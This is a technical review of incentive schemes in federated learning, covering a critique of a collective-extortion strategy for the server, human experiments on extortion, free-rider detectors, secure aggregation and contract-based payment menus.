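Here *W*_C is the payoff the device expects from full training, *W*_D is the payoff it expects from holding data back, and *W* is their average, weighted by how often the device does each. The rule comes from evolutionary biology, where a trait spreads if its carriers do better than average. If *q* is 50%, *W*_C is 1.5 and *W*_D is 1, then *W* is 1.25 and *q* rises to 60%. As long as *W*_C stays above *W*_D, *q* keeps rising towards 100%. The device does not need to understand the server's strategy or know what the other players earn.

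The proof therefore only has to show that *W*_C is larger than *W*_D. Hu and colleagues begin with identical devices, which all behave alike and earn the same. The enforced relation then becomes

*ū* = *v* + (*Ū* − *U*ᶠ) / (*n*χ)

so a device's payoff rises and falls with the server's. Whether or not the server returns the model, its payoff is 25 units higher when the devices train in full than when they defect. By this equation, each device's payoff is then higher by 25/(8χ), or about 1.6 units at a factor of 2. Full training looks better in both cases, and *q* climbs to 100%.

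When devices differ, the proof makes the same comparison for one device, with every other device's strategy held fixed. The proof uses a relation that holds only for long-run averages as if it held for each task. In this second case, it also counts the profit from all eight devices as if it came from one.

Hu and colleagues argue that the server will return the model once all the devices train in full, because keeping it for good would push the devices below their full-cooperation payoffs, and the relation between their payoffs and the server's would then push the server below its own. The return probabilities show this more directly, since the server is certain to return the model when every device cooperates. But the relation holds only while the server follows the strategy. The server can still profit in the short run by abandoning the strategy and keeping the model, so the scheme relies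 on a server that values future tasks enough to follow its own rule, or that cannot easily change it.

### The simulation

Hu and colleagues tested the strategy on their simulated eight-device system. They drew each device's values and savings at random from fixed ranges and averaged every experiment over 20 repetitions. Only the accuracy curve came from real training. They calculated everything else, including the devices' decisions, on a desktop computer, so the results show how the adjustment rule behaves but not how the owners of real devices would act.

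The server's profit in the simulation depends on the model's error rate ε through an S-shaped curve:

profit = 50 / (1 + e^(10ε − 5))

The curve is steep around an error of 50% and almost flat below 10%, so the server gets about 97% of the profit it could gain from all eight devices when only one trains in full. If profit rose in proportion to accuracy, it would get about 80%.

Hu and colleagues compared collective extortion with four well-known strategies for the server. In the first two, the server always returns the model or always keeps it. In tit-for-tat, it copies the device's previous choice. In win-stay-lose-shift, it repeats its own last choice if that brought a high payoff and otherwise switches. They followed one device, which began by training in full with a probability of 10%, 40%, 60% or 90%. Payoffs in the table are relative to universal cooperation.

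| Server's strategy | Device's cooperation in the end | Payoffs in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Collective extortion | Full | Server and device both close to their full-cooperation level |
| Always return the model | Near zero | Server far below the device |
| Always keep the model | Near zero | Both lower than under collective extortion, server slightly below the device |
| Tit-for-tat | Near zero | Similar to always keeping the model |
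| Win-stay-lose-shift | Near zero | Server below the device, but better off than if it always returned the model |

Under collective extortion, the device reached full cooperation from all four starting points, and sooner when it began with a higher probability.

It is hard to see why devices that follow their payoffs would drift to full cooperation under collective extortion but to none under tit-for-tat. Press and Dyson point out that tit-for-tat is itself a zero-determinant strategy, the special case with a factor of 1. The two strategies are also very close in the mid-range example, where collective extortion has a factor of 9/8 and the strongest reaction. The server always returns the model after all eight devices have trained in full and never after all eight have defected, and tit-for-tat does the same if the devices all act alike. In any single task, a device earns more by holding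 data back under all five strategies. Perhaps the simulation computes the devices' payoffs from the enforced relation, as the proof does, when the server uses collective extortion, and from the current task when it uses any other strategy. Hu and colleagues do not describe that step in enough detail to confirm this.

Hu and colleagues also varied the extortion factor for a device that started at 50%. It reached full cooperation after about 10 tasks at a factor of 1 and about 50 at a factor of 4. The final payoffs were the same, so the higher factor delayed cooperation without gaining the server anything. They advise against demanding a very unequal relation. The delay fits the calculation above, in which a higher factor leaves the devices less to gain from training. The factor of 1 is doubtful, since it is below the minimum of 9/8 for mid-range devices. It is feasible only if the devices'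 combined net gain is at least 9 units, and Hu and colleagues report the ranges they drew from but not the values drawn.

A server that trains one new model a month needs 10 months to complete 10 tasks and more than four years to complete 50, with the same eight devices taking part throughout.

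## Whether the shared threat restrains one device, and how people respond

Collective extortion ties the server's payoff to the combined payoff of all the devices, but each owner usually decides for only one device. If seven devices train on all their data and the eighth does not, the server still gets an excellent model, and any punishment falls on all eight. Whether the strategy secures full contribution therefore depends on how much more often the server withholds the model when one device defects.

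### What the proof charges to one device

In their proof for identical devices, Hu and colleagues compare a task in which all eight devices train in full with one in which all eight hold data back. This comparison is fair if one party, such as a manufacturer whose software runs on all the devices, chooses for every device.

The proof for devices that differ matters more when the devices have independent owners, and this is the proof that credits a single device with the profit from all eight devices.

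In the mid-range example, that profit is about 25 units. The proof divides it by the extortion factor, so at a factor of 2 the device appears to lose 12.5 units by defecting, which is impossible because a mid-range device always gets between 0 and 2 units in a task. According to Hu and colleagues' own error and profit curves, the server loses only 0.013 units when one of eight devices defects. Using that figure in the proof reduces the device's apparent loss to less than 0.01 units.

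The proof also wrongly holds the other devices' average payoffs fixed, even though those devices lose too whenever the server withholds the model.

### What a lone defector earns

The figures below show what a defector loses. They are calculated from the strategy's formulas, and Hu and colleagues do not report them. The calculation assumes eight mid-range devices that each keep to one action, and an extortion factor of 2.

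In the long run, the server withholds the model in this share of tasks:

(*L* + χ*K*) / (*c* + χ*V*)

As before, *L* is the server's lost profit and *K* is what the defectors save, and *c* + χ*V* is 40. The expression follows from the enforced payoff relation alone, so the share doesn't depend on how strongly the server reacts to each defection.

With one defector, *L* is 0.013 and *K* is 0.5, so the server withholds the model in (0.013 + 1) / 40, or 2.5%, of tasks. The model is worth 1.5 units, so the defector loses about 0.04 units per task on average. It saves 0.5 units in every task, so its average payoff rises by 0.46, from 1.5 to 1.96.

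| Devices that defect | Tasks in which the server withholds the model | Payoff of a device that trains in full | Payoff of a device that defects | Server's payoff compared with universal cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.50 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.46 | 1.96 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 1.42 | 1.92 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 10.2% | 1.35 | 1.85 | +1.5 |
| 6 | 15.7% | 1.27 | 1.77 | +2.2 |
| 7 | 19.1% | 1.21 | 1.71 | +2.4 |
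| 8 | 80.7% | – | 0.79 | −11.4 |

When all eight devices defect, each ends up 0.71 units worse off than if all had cooperated. The loss was 0.74 in the earlier example, which rounded the server's 24.3-unit gain from full training up to 25.

The last column shows that the server gains from the first seven defections. Each one reduces the model's accuracy only slightly and gives the server a reason to withhold the model more often, saving 16 units each time it does. The enforced relation still holds. With one defector, for example, the devices together gain 0.2 units and the server gains twice as much. The strategy works as designed, but that is not enough to stop a single device from defecting.

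To deter a lone defector, the server would have to withhold the model in at least a third of tasks, because defecting saves the device 0.5 units and the model is worth 1.5. Raising the extortion factor can't achieve this. As the factor grows without limit, the share of tasks in which one defector causes the server to withhold the model approaches 0.5/12, or about 4%.

Larger groups weaken the threat further. If each additional device is also mid-range and costs the server another 2 units to supply, one defector among *n* devices causes the server to withhold the model in about 20%/*n* of tasks. With 100 devices, that is 0.2% of tasks, or one extra withheld model about every 40 years for a server that trains one model a month.

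### Where independent devices would settle

A device does better by defecting unless it is the only one still training in full. The first device to defect raises its payoff from 1.50 to 1.96, and the seventh still raises its payoff from 1.27 to 1.71. The last contributor would fall from 1.21 to 0.79 by defecting, so it keeps training. None of the seven defectors would gain by joining it, because the payoff of a device that did so would fall from 1.71 to 1.27.

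One contributor and seven defectors is therefore a Nash equilibrium among devices with fixed actions. Any of the eight can be the contributor, but no other number of contributors is stable.

This outcome is much better than when every device defects and the server never returns the model. The contributor gets 1.21 units rather than 0.5, and the model's error rate is about 12% rather than 50%. But the server trains on only about 845 of the 6,000 available images, and one owner bears nearly all the burden. The server has little incentive to prevent this, since it earns 2.4 units more than under universal cooperation. Even an owner who controlled all eight devices would choose this arrangement over universal cooperation, because it raises their combined payoff from 12 units to 13.2.

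Devices might instead choose at random in each task, as they do in Hu and colleagues' simulation. If all eight train in full with the same probability and care only about their long-run averages, the two actions are equally good when that probability is about 9%. Above that, a device does better by training less often. So if the other seven devices behave in the same way as the simulated one, its probability of training in full should fall from all four starting points, the lowest of which was 10%. In the simulation it rose to full cooperation from all four, which strengthens the suspicion that the simulation takes its payoffs from the enforced relation.

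The result holds even if the server's profit curve has no flat top. If profit instead rises in proportion to accuracy, a lone defector still gains about 0.46 units, and one contributor with seven defectors is still an equilibrium.

The threat can fail even when each device's data is harder to replace. Suppose every device accounts for an equal eighth of the server's gain, or about 3 units. Each defection then raises the share of tasks without a model by 10 percentage points. The defector loses 0.15 units as a result but saves 0.5, so now even the last contributor does better by defecting, and all eight defect. The threat restrains a mid-range device only if that device's defection alone would take away more than 12 units, or about half of the server's total gain from full training.

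### Threatening each device separately

The best reply to this objection is that the server could withhold the next model only from a device that held data back. That device would then save 0.5 units each time it defected but lose a model worth 1.5, while the other seven would lose nothing. Withholding the model with any probability above one third would be enough to deter a device that values the next task as much as the present one.

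Hu and colleagues consider applying extortion to one device at a time but reject it as inefficient, without calculating how inefficient it would be. It would not need more computation, since eight separate two-player strategies require four probabilities each, or 32 in total, compared with 512 for the shared strategy. Their notation initially gives the server a separate action towards each device, but they later merge these actions into one.

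Threatening each device separately requires the server to identify which devices defected, but so does the shared strategy when devices differ. A server that can run collective extortion as designed therefore has enough information to punish defectors individually. Identifying defectors requires some way to check each device's training, and without one the server can run neither strategy properly.

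The separate threat must also be direct. Suppose the other seven devices trained in full and the server applied the same kind of payoff relation to one constant defector, with a factor of 2. The server would withhold the model from that device in only 20% of tasks, and the device would still gain about 0.2 units. This happens because the relation links the device's payoff to the server's, and the server loses almost nothing when one device out of eight defects.

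In the example, once seven devices train in full, the eighth adds 0.013 units to the server's profit, but sending it the model costs 2 units. A separate threat could make that device contribute, but the server would be better off leaving it out.

Withholding the finished model, from one device or from all, is also a weaker punishment than the payoffs suggest. Devices receive the current shared model in every training round, so one that takes part in the last round already has a model that includes everything learned in earlier rounds. It misses only the final averaging step, and it can improve its copy with its own data.

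In the game, a device that doesn't get the finished model has nothing, but in practice it still has the last copy it received. For a mid-range device, even guaranteed punishment deters defection only if that copy is worth less than 1 unit, or two thirds of the finished model's value. Late in training, successive versions of a model usually differ little, so the copy may well be worth more. The threat is stronger if the server picks only some devices in each round, because most devices will then hold older copies. If it picks ten out of 100 at random, a device's latest copy is typically several rounds old, though that copy may still be good enough once training has nearly converged.

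### Shared threats in multi-player theory

*Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) extended Press and Dyson's determinant argument from two players to *N*. Its derivation already contains the main step in Hu and colleagues' version.

Pan and colleagues also simplify the strategy from 2^*N* probabilities to 2*N*, because a player in a public goods game needs to know only how many others contributed, not which ones. If all eight devices were identical, the same shortcut would reduce the server's 512 probabilities to 18, one for each combination of the server's last choice and the number of contributors, from zero to eight.

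They examine two uses of this control. In the first, a player fixes the total payoff of all the others, whatever they do. This is possible only if

*N* ≤ 2*r* / (*r* − 1)

where *r* is the number by which the common pot is multiplied. If the pot doubles, the group can have at most four players.

In the second use, a player extorts the others. In large groups, the extortion factor, measured against the others' average gain, can't exceed *r*/(*r* − 1). A small *r* allows a high factor but leaves little profit to extort. At *r* = 1.1, the limit is 11, but each unit in the pot brings the group only 0.1 units of profit. Pan and colleagues conclude that adding players or making the pot more productive limits what an extortioner can do.

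Hilbe and colleagues, in their 2014 work on alliances, put these strategies into a common form that applies to any symmetric social dilemma:

average payoff of the others = *s* × own payoff + (1 − *s*) × *l*

The baseline *l* is the payoff everyone gets if all players use the same strategy, and it must lie between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The slope *s* determines how closely the others' payoffs follow the player's own. A slope of 1 makes the strategy fair, because the player gets the same as the others on average. A slope of 0 fixes the others' average payoff at *l*.

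When the slope is between 0 and 1, the baseline again determines whether a strategy is extortionate or generous, and collective extortion again counts as generous. With eight devices and a factor of 2, collective extortion has a slope of 1/16, so the average device loses one unit for every 16 that the server loses.

Hilbe and colleagues describe full cooperation as the *collective* best reply to an extortionate strategy in their games. With two players, a collective reply is the same as an individual one, because only one player is replying. In a larger group, a reply can be best for the other players together even though each of them would gain by being the only one to depart from it.

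Their 2015 simulations show how group size widens this gap. If everyone in a public goods game plays the same generous strategy, a single defector earns more than the others once the group is larger than

(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

At a slope of 0.8, a defector gains in any group of more than six. A generous player forgives part of every shortfall, and in a large group one defector causes only a small shortfall. The formula reflects the same weakness as a server and its devices, but it does not apply to them directly because it assumes all players have the same role and strategy.

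Hilbe and colleagues also simulated one player who kept a fixed strategy while the others adapted, which is closer to the server's situation. The adapting players could switch between five strategies and tended to keep those with higher payoffs. In small groups, they mostly became cooperative if the fixed player's cooperation depended on theirs. In groups of eight, the fixed player's strategy made almost no difference, except that the others favoured constant defection if the fixed player always cooperated.

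That player was one of eight contributors, so its choice had only a small effect on each of the others. The server has far more power over each device, but it also reacts to the group as a whole, which one device barely influences.

### How people respond to extortion and generosity

Owners may not adjust their devices by comparing average payoffs, as the theory assumes. No laboratory study seems to have tested a shared threat in federated learning, but several have tested how people respond to zero-determinant strategies in the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

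Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, recruited 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds for money against a computer program, without knowing what kind of opponent they had or how long the game would last. Half the students faced an extortionate program and half a generous one. The stronger extortionate version used the factor of 3 from Press and Dyson's example, but reacted twice as strongly. It never cooperated in the round after a student defected.

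In every version, the student would have earned the most by always cooperating. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

The difference grew as the game went on:

| | Against extortion | Against generosity |
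|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Cooperation in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who always cooperated in the last ten rounds | Under 14% | Over 63% |
| Students who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | A third | 1 of 30 |

Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose too little to rule out chance. Slow learning alone can't easily explain the difference from the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperation. Against strong extortion, cooperating 10 percentage points less often reduced a student's earnings by about 1.1 cents a round and the program's by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' reluctance to cooperate as costly punishment of an unfair partner, and more than half the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

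Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether the result depended on the length of the game or on what people knew about their opponent. They used the stronger extortionate and generous programs with 256 students, in games of 60 or 500 rounds. Only some of the students knew they were playing a computer.

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. It then earned 2.943 points a round, compared with 2.263 for the generous program. Students cooperated at similar rates with both, 68.4% and 64.5%, so the extortionate program gained its lead by taking a larger share. Cooperation with it rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about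 the same. When students didn't know, the generous program earned more at both lengths. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine, and that they need many rounds to work out a strategy that involves chance.

A federated learning server resembles an opponent that people know is a computer, especially if its operator publishes the rule it follows. But if each task trains one model and the server trains one a month, 500 tasks would take nearly 42 years. The conditions in which extortion did well are therefore realistic only for systems that train new models very often.

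The students also faced a fixed program, whereas a human operator can change the server's strategy. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), students played each other for 49 rounds. Without a bonus, players cooperated in 55% of rounds, and several used something close to a generous strategy. In other games, one or both players could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Cooperation fell to 35% in these games, and the winners often played extortionately.

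The extortioners' partners sometimes defected in return, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players, and came out ahead only because of the bonus. A server's operator usually has no such bonus, because it profits from a good model rather than from outdoing the devices. This evidence therefore favours setting the baseline at universal cooperation, as in Hu and colleagues' strategy, over the truly extortionate version.

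Extortion may also make owners less willing to stay. Becks and Milinski asked the students whether they would play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 for "very much" to 7 for "not at all". Generous players received an average rating of 2.0, while extortioners received 5.1 when only they could win the bonus.

Suppose the owners of the eight simulated devices cooperated as often as the students in the 2014 experiment. On Hu and colleagues' error curve, the model would get about 6.2% of digits wrong at the students' cooperation rate against extortion and 3.9% at their rate against generosity, compared with 3.0% if everyone trained in full. The error rate under generosity might be quite acceptable for the server, even though the devices would contribute well below their full amount.

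But these rates probably overstate what a shared threat would achieve among self-interested owners. A student who defected faced a reaction to that choice alone and would have earned more by always cooperating. A device owner in a group of eight earns more by defecting and may never notice the extra 2.5% of tasks without a model. Some owners might still contribute out of fairness, while others might stop after losing a model through no fault of their own.

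*A Multi-player Game for Studying Federated Learning Incentive Schemes* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents FedGame, a tool that could help answer such questions. People play the part of data owners and choose what to do under different incentive schemes, and the software can analyse and display their decisions. *Multi-agent incentive mechanism testbed simulator* (Ng, 2020) describes the player as a business that decides whether to join competing groups of data owners, and suggests using the recorded choices to design better incentives. Neither publication reports how people played, and no later study appears to have reported results from the tool.

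## Telling which devices really trained

A server that wants to pay only the devices that trained, or withhold the model from those that didn't, has to tell the two groups apart. Paying every device the same amount avoids this problem but gives none of them a reason to train. To judge whether a device trained, the server has only the device's update, updates from other devices and earlier rounds, whatever the device reports about itself and, in some cases, a test set (labelled examples on which the server can try out a model).

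### Putting a number on a contribution

*FedRandom* (2026) distinguishes contribution measures that rely on participants' own reports, measures that use auction prices, and measures that the server computes from the updates. The most common computed measure is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. A device's Shapley value is the average improvement in the model when that device joins the training, taken over every order in which the devices could join one at a time. This divides the credit fairly, but the server has to evaluate a model for every group of devices. Eight devices can form 255 groups, and 20 can form more than a million.

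Leave-one-out, which compares the full model with one that lacks a single device's contribution, takes less computation than the Shapley value but can give a very different result. On the error curve that Hu and colleagues fitted, eight devices that train in full reduce the error from 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten digits, to 3%. The Shapley value credits each device with nearly 11 of those 87 percentage points. Leave-one-out credits each with only 0.3, because the other seven devices do almost as well without it. A server that paid by leave-one-out would pay almost nothing to devices that are valuable as a group.

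Computed scores are also easy to distort. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, found that scores can change substantially depending on how the server combines updates, and that participants can manipulate their updates to raise their own scores or lower others'.

### How S2-WEF looks for faked training

A server can also look for signs that a participant faked its update, without measuring how much the update contributed. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) presents S2-WEF, a detector of this kind. It targets participants that train honestly at first and later submit the difference between two earlier versions of the shared model. This fake is hard to spot because it comes from real training that other participants did one round earlier.

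Each participant sends its update and a table with one entry for every weight in the model's next-to-last layer. At each step of local training, it adds 1 to the entry of each weight that changed by more than the layer's average. After 300 steps, every entry lies between 0 and 300. A free rider that made up only the final result has no steps to count, so every entry in the simplest forgery is either 0 or 300. Nakamura also designed a better forgery, which splits the old difference into 300 small steps, adds a little noise to each and counts the changes as an honest participant would.

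The server has all the earlier shared models, so it can produce the simple forgery itself. It subtracts one model from the next, marks the weights that changed by more than the average, and multiplies the marks by the number of steps. In every training round, it then gives each participant two scores:

- a similarity score, which is high if the participant's table closely matches the simulated forgery;
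- a deviation score, which is high if the table differs from those of the other participants.

Each score catches fakes that the other misses. On a set of income records, the similarity score alone caught 99.6% of Nakamura's improved forgeries and the deviation score caught none. When free riders instead returned the shared model with random noise added, the deviation score caught all of them and the similarity score caught none.

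The server tries to divide the participants into two groups by their scores. If the groups are not clearly separate, it clears everyone. Otherwise it suspects the group further from the median, and leaves that group's updates out of the round's average if at least half its members exceed the similarity threshold or at least half exceed the deviation threshold.

### How well it works

Nakamura tested S2-WEF in 40 settings, combining four datasets, even or uneven spread of data among the participants, and five kinds of fake. One of ten participants stopped training after the second round. The F1 score combines the share of free riders caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and is 1 when there are no mistakes. The average F1 was at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 settings. The lowest, 0.861, came from unevenly spread income records, where an honest participant's table resembled the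 simulated forgery in one of five runs. An earlier detector that compares participants only with each other scored zero in some settings where S2-WEF scored above 0.9.

The participants in these tests represented organisations such as companies, not phones. Most tests had ten participants, and none had more than 50. Accuracy held up with 50 participants, but the server has to compare every pair of tables, which means 45 comparisons for ten participants and nearly 500,000 for a thousand. Nakamura acknowledges that this may be impractical for large numbers of devices and suggests comparing each device with only a sample of the others.

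The false accusations matter more for incentives than the F1 scores suggest. When nobody was free riding, S2-WEF still flagged honest participants 8.8% of the time on the income records and 9.7% of the time on small colour images. With ten participants, that is almost one per round. One likely reason is that the server sets the deviation threshold just below the highest score in each round, so somebody always exceeds it. Leaving out an honest update does little harm to the model, whose accuracy on the images fell only from 90.3% to 90.1%, but fining an honest participant in one round out of ten would be much harder to justify. As a penalty deters more free riding, a larger share of the accusations falls on honest participants.

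S2-WEF also assumes that fewer than half of the participants are free riders, because it treats the median as honest. In Hu and colleagues' eight-device game, seven devices would defect under collective extortion. If they defected by faking their updates, the median would reflect the defectors, and the one honest device would look suspicious. The detector may therefore help protect a group that mostly cooperates, but it can't be relied on to restore cooperation once most devices have stopped training.

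Detection alone doesn't change the incentives either. In Nakamura's system, flagged participants still receive the shared model, so a free rider loses nothing when the server flags it. Nakamura leaves the design of rewards and penalties to future work.

### A free rider or an honest device with unusual data

Other detectors score how useful an update is and treat very low scores as a sign of free riding. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, look at how evenly an update is spread across the classes that the model has to tell apart, such as the ten digits. They examine only the model's final layer and calculate approximately

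entropy = −Σ *p*_c × log *p*_c

where *p*_c is the share of the update's strength that goes to class *c*. An update spread evenly over ten digits scores about 2.30, and one spread over two digits scores 0.69. The server needs no test set, which is an advantage because such a set may not exist or may not resemble the participants' data.

Entropy is a weaker indicator of the amount of data when every participant has a balanced mix of classes. Ukaye and colleagues therefore combine it with a measure of how closely each update matches the shared one. In tests with five participants on small colour images, the correlation between the scores and the accuracy each participant could reach by training alone ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. With 100 participants and a more natural division of handwriting data, it was only 0.40.

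Accuracy when training alone is a questionable standard. The only device with images of sevens would do badly alone and have low entropy, no matter how much the shared model needed its data.

Researchers call a participant with rare and valuable data a Maverick. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CELM, a method for recognising such participants. For each participant's model and each class, the server starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it 200 times to make the model's response for that class as strong as possible. If the classes are digits, a model that has learned sevens well should respond more strongly for that class than one that has hardly seen any. The server then works out each participant's share of the total response for each class and averages the shares over all classes.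 If only one of several devices has sevens, it gets most of the credit for sevens, however few other digits it has.

The test included a free rider with a few common classes, alone or with a Maverick. The table shows results on small colour images. The ranking score is the probability that a method ranks the free rider below an honest participant, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The false-alarm rate is an average over several cut-offs.

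| What the server measures | Ranking score without a Maverick | Ranking score with a Maverick | False alarms with a Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on a test set | 0.76 | 0.67 | 32% |
| Similarity to the average update | 0.96 | 0.08 | 15% |
| Similarity to the shared update, class by class | 1.00 | 0.97 | 7% |
| Response to each class (CELM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11% |

Scoring participants by their similarity to the average fails badly when there is a Maverick, because it penalises participants for having data that nobody else has. CELM ranks the free rider last every time, but the server still has to set a cut-off, and on average its cut-offs also flag some honest participants as free riders.

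CELM also handles changes in participants' behaviour poorly, because it calculates their scores during the first 5% of rounds and then freezes them. In a task of 200 rounds, a device could train honestly for ten rounds, stop, and keep its good score for the other 190. The tests involved only five or six participants, and the repeated adjustments for every class and participant would take a lot of computation with many more.

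### Training honestly on part of the data

None of the tests above shows that a method can reliably detect partial training, which is how devices defect in Hu and colleagues' game. Only the entropy method was tested on anything similar.

All the free riders in Nakamura's tests stop training completely. A device that trains on half its data sends a real update and a real table. Taking half as many steps would halve the highest possible entry, which might expose the device, but it fills in the table itself and could double the entries. It could also go through its half of the data twice, although it would then save no computing.

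In the closest test, Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues had one of five participants copy a very small dataset until it was as large as the average. Their method usually identified this participant in the middle and later stages of training, but early on it missed more cases and sometimes flagged honest participants. The test resembles the extreme defection in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where a device uses 13 of its 750 images. It is weak evidence that the method would catch a device that uses half of its images, because a random half of a balanced dataset is still balanced and the entropy would probably hardly change.

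A more basic difficulty is that these scores compare a device with other devices, whereas defection in the game depends on how much of its own data a device uses. A device that trains on 5,000 of its 10,000 images defects, yet it probably contributes more than one that trains on all of its 750. This may not matter to a server that pays for useful updates, but a server that threatens to punish defection would need information about the 5,000 images the device left out.

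### When the server sees only the sum

All three methods also assume that the server can inspect what each participant sends. Secure aggregation, which Google uses for its phone keyboard, is meant to prevent this.

*DisAgg* (2026) describes the usual way devices hide their updates, which is with random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the total. Suppose one device's update is 5 and another's is 3. They secretly agree on a random number, say 40, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 45 and −37. Neither number reveals anything useful on its own, but they add up to the correct total of 8. A real system does this for every number in the update.

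A server that sees only the sum of the updates can't calculate a single update's entropy or probe one participant's model. S2-WEF could in principle still compare the tables if participants sent them unmasked, but the tables would reveal something about each participant's training. The server also couldn't check whether a table matched the participant's hidden update, or remove a suspicious update from the sum.

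In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and Graell i Amat (2026) note that the Shapley value is also incompatible with secure aggregation, while leave-one-out is crude and relies on participants to evaluate themselves. They propose two scores that work when updates are hidden. One satisfies standard fairness conditions, and the other removes self-evaluation to make manipulation harder. They designed both for organisations, and phones that join for only a few rounds may be harder to assess.

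*FedPoP* (2025) instead uses a proof of participation that works alongside secure aggregation. Such a proof could support paying devices for taking part, but it doesn't show how much of its data a device used.

### Paying by the score

If the server can inspect updates, it can base payments on them. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction, a way of rewarding truthful answers when nobody can check them directly. The server uses its own test set to compare each device's model with that of another device chosen at random, and pays more when the expected gap in performance is smaller.

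The payment formula depends on how far each device's mix of classes is from a public reference mix:

payment = *f*(*Q* / (Φδ*ₖ*² + Φδ*ⱼ*² + Υ))

Here δ*ₖ* is the device's distance and δ*ⱼ* is that of its randomly chosen peer. A δ of 0 means a perfect match. If the reference has equal numbers of all ten digits, a device with equal numbers of only two digits has a δ of 0.8. The server chooses *Q* to set the level of pay. Φ and Υ are constants that depend on the training process, and *f* rises more and more slowly. Devices can earn more by collecting examples of the classes they lack, but this takes effort.

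Pang and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists under certain conditions on the devices' payoffs. They state that the usual free-riding equilibrium does not exist in their setting. If collecting data costs too much, there can also be an equilibrium in which nobody takes part. In their simulations on four image datasets, a device that put in more or less effort than the calculated optimum earned less on average.

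That conclusion depends on the server knowing or correctly inferring δ, which it can't observe directly. If the server based pay only on the measured gap between two models, two free riders that returned the shared model unchanged would have a gap of zero and get the highest pay, so the server would also have to check that the models had improved.

The formula can even pay a device more for training on only part of its data. Suppose a device has 300 images of one digit and 50 of each of the other nine, which gives it a δ of 0.3. If it discards 250 images of the common digit, its δ falls to 0 and its pay rises, although it now trains on only 500 of its 750 images. Pang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the server adjust *Q* to discourage it, but the server would have to notice what the device had discarded.

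### Raising the score without improving the model

Once pay depends on a score, participants have a reason to optimize for the score itself. Kim and colleagues tested what can happen in an experiment with 30 participants and pictures of ten kinds of clothing, only five of which were in the public test. Nine participants left the other five kinds out of their training and tailored their models to the public test.

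| Accuracy of the shared model | Everyone trains honestly | Nine participants game the score |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds in the public test | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| All ten kinds | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Five kinds not in the public test | 89.8% | 86.2% |

These nine participants were defecting in Hu and colleagues' sense, and a server that paid by the public score would have rewarded them for it. The model would have seemed to improve even by overall accuracy. Only someone who cares about the five neglected kinds would see the loss, and Kim and colleagues chose those kinds as their measure of the model's real value.

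The obvious remedy is to test what matters to the server. In a related experiment, the gaming lowered accuracy on the neglected kinds by 5.2 percentage points when the score ignored them. When they made up 60% of the score, the loss was still 2.9 points.

Keeping more of the test secret can reduce both participation and the model's real value. In a separate, highly simplified simulation, Kim and colleagues cut the weight of the public score from 100% to 20%. This brought the score closer to the model's real value, but participation fell from 67% to 60% and the real value fell by about 9%. Making penalties five times as severe reduced the share of value lost to gaming only slightly, from 66.8% to 64.3%.

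Kim and colleagues also tried auditing only some of the participants. When the server audited a quarter of them, it could rank six patterns of gaming almost correctly by the damage they did, though it raised one false alarm. But these audits measure the model's accuracy on data that the participants hold, so the server must either gain access to that data or trust the participants to report the results.

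## Contracts written for devices of different kinds

A server that could check every device's work would still have to decide how much to pay for it. In the eight-device game, a single payment high enough to get every device to contribute overpays most of them, and owners have a reason to overstate their costs.

Contract theory, a branch of economics, offers a partial solution. The server publishes a menu of contracts, each pairing an amount of work with a payment, instead of posting a single price for everyone. It designs the menu so that each device does best by choosing the contract meant for its own kind. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call this the most common approach in federated learning with a central server, which acts as the employer.

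### A menu for two kinds of device

*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) analyses a buyer who needs work from a producer whose cost per unit is either low or high. Suppose that training on each unit of data costs a cheap device 1 and an expensive device 2, and that the two kinds are equally common. Training on *q* units is worth 8√*q* to the server, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

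If the server knows which device is which, it asks each for more data until the value of another unit, 4/√*q*, falls to that device's cost per unit. The cheap device trains on 16 units and the expensive one on 4. The server pays them exactly their total costs, 16 and 8, and makes a profit of 16 from the cheap device and 8 from the expensive one, or 12 on average.

This menu fails if the server can't tell the devices apart. A low-cost device that takes the small contract gets 8 for work that costs it 4, but it would make no profit on the large contract. Every device therefore takes the small contract, and the server's average profit drops to 8.

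To attract cheap devices to the large contract, the server has to leave them as much profit there as they could make by taking the small contract meant for expensive devices. This profit, which economists call an information rent, is the difference in cost per unit times the amount of data in the small contract, or 1 × 4 = 4. The server could pay 20 for the 16 units and earn 10 on average.

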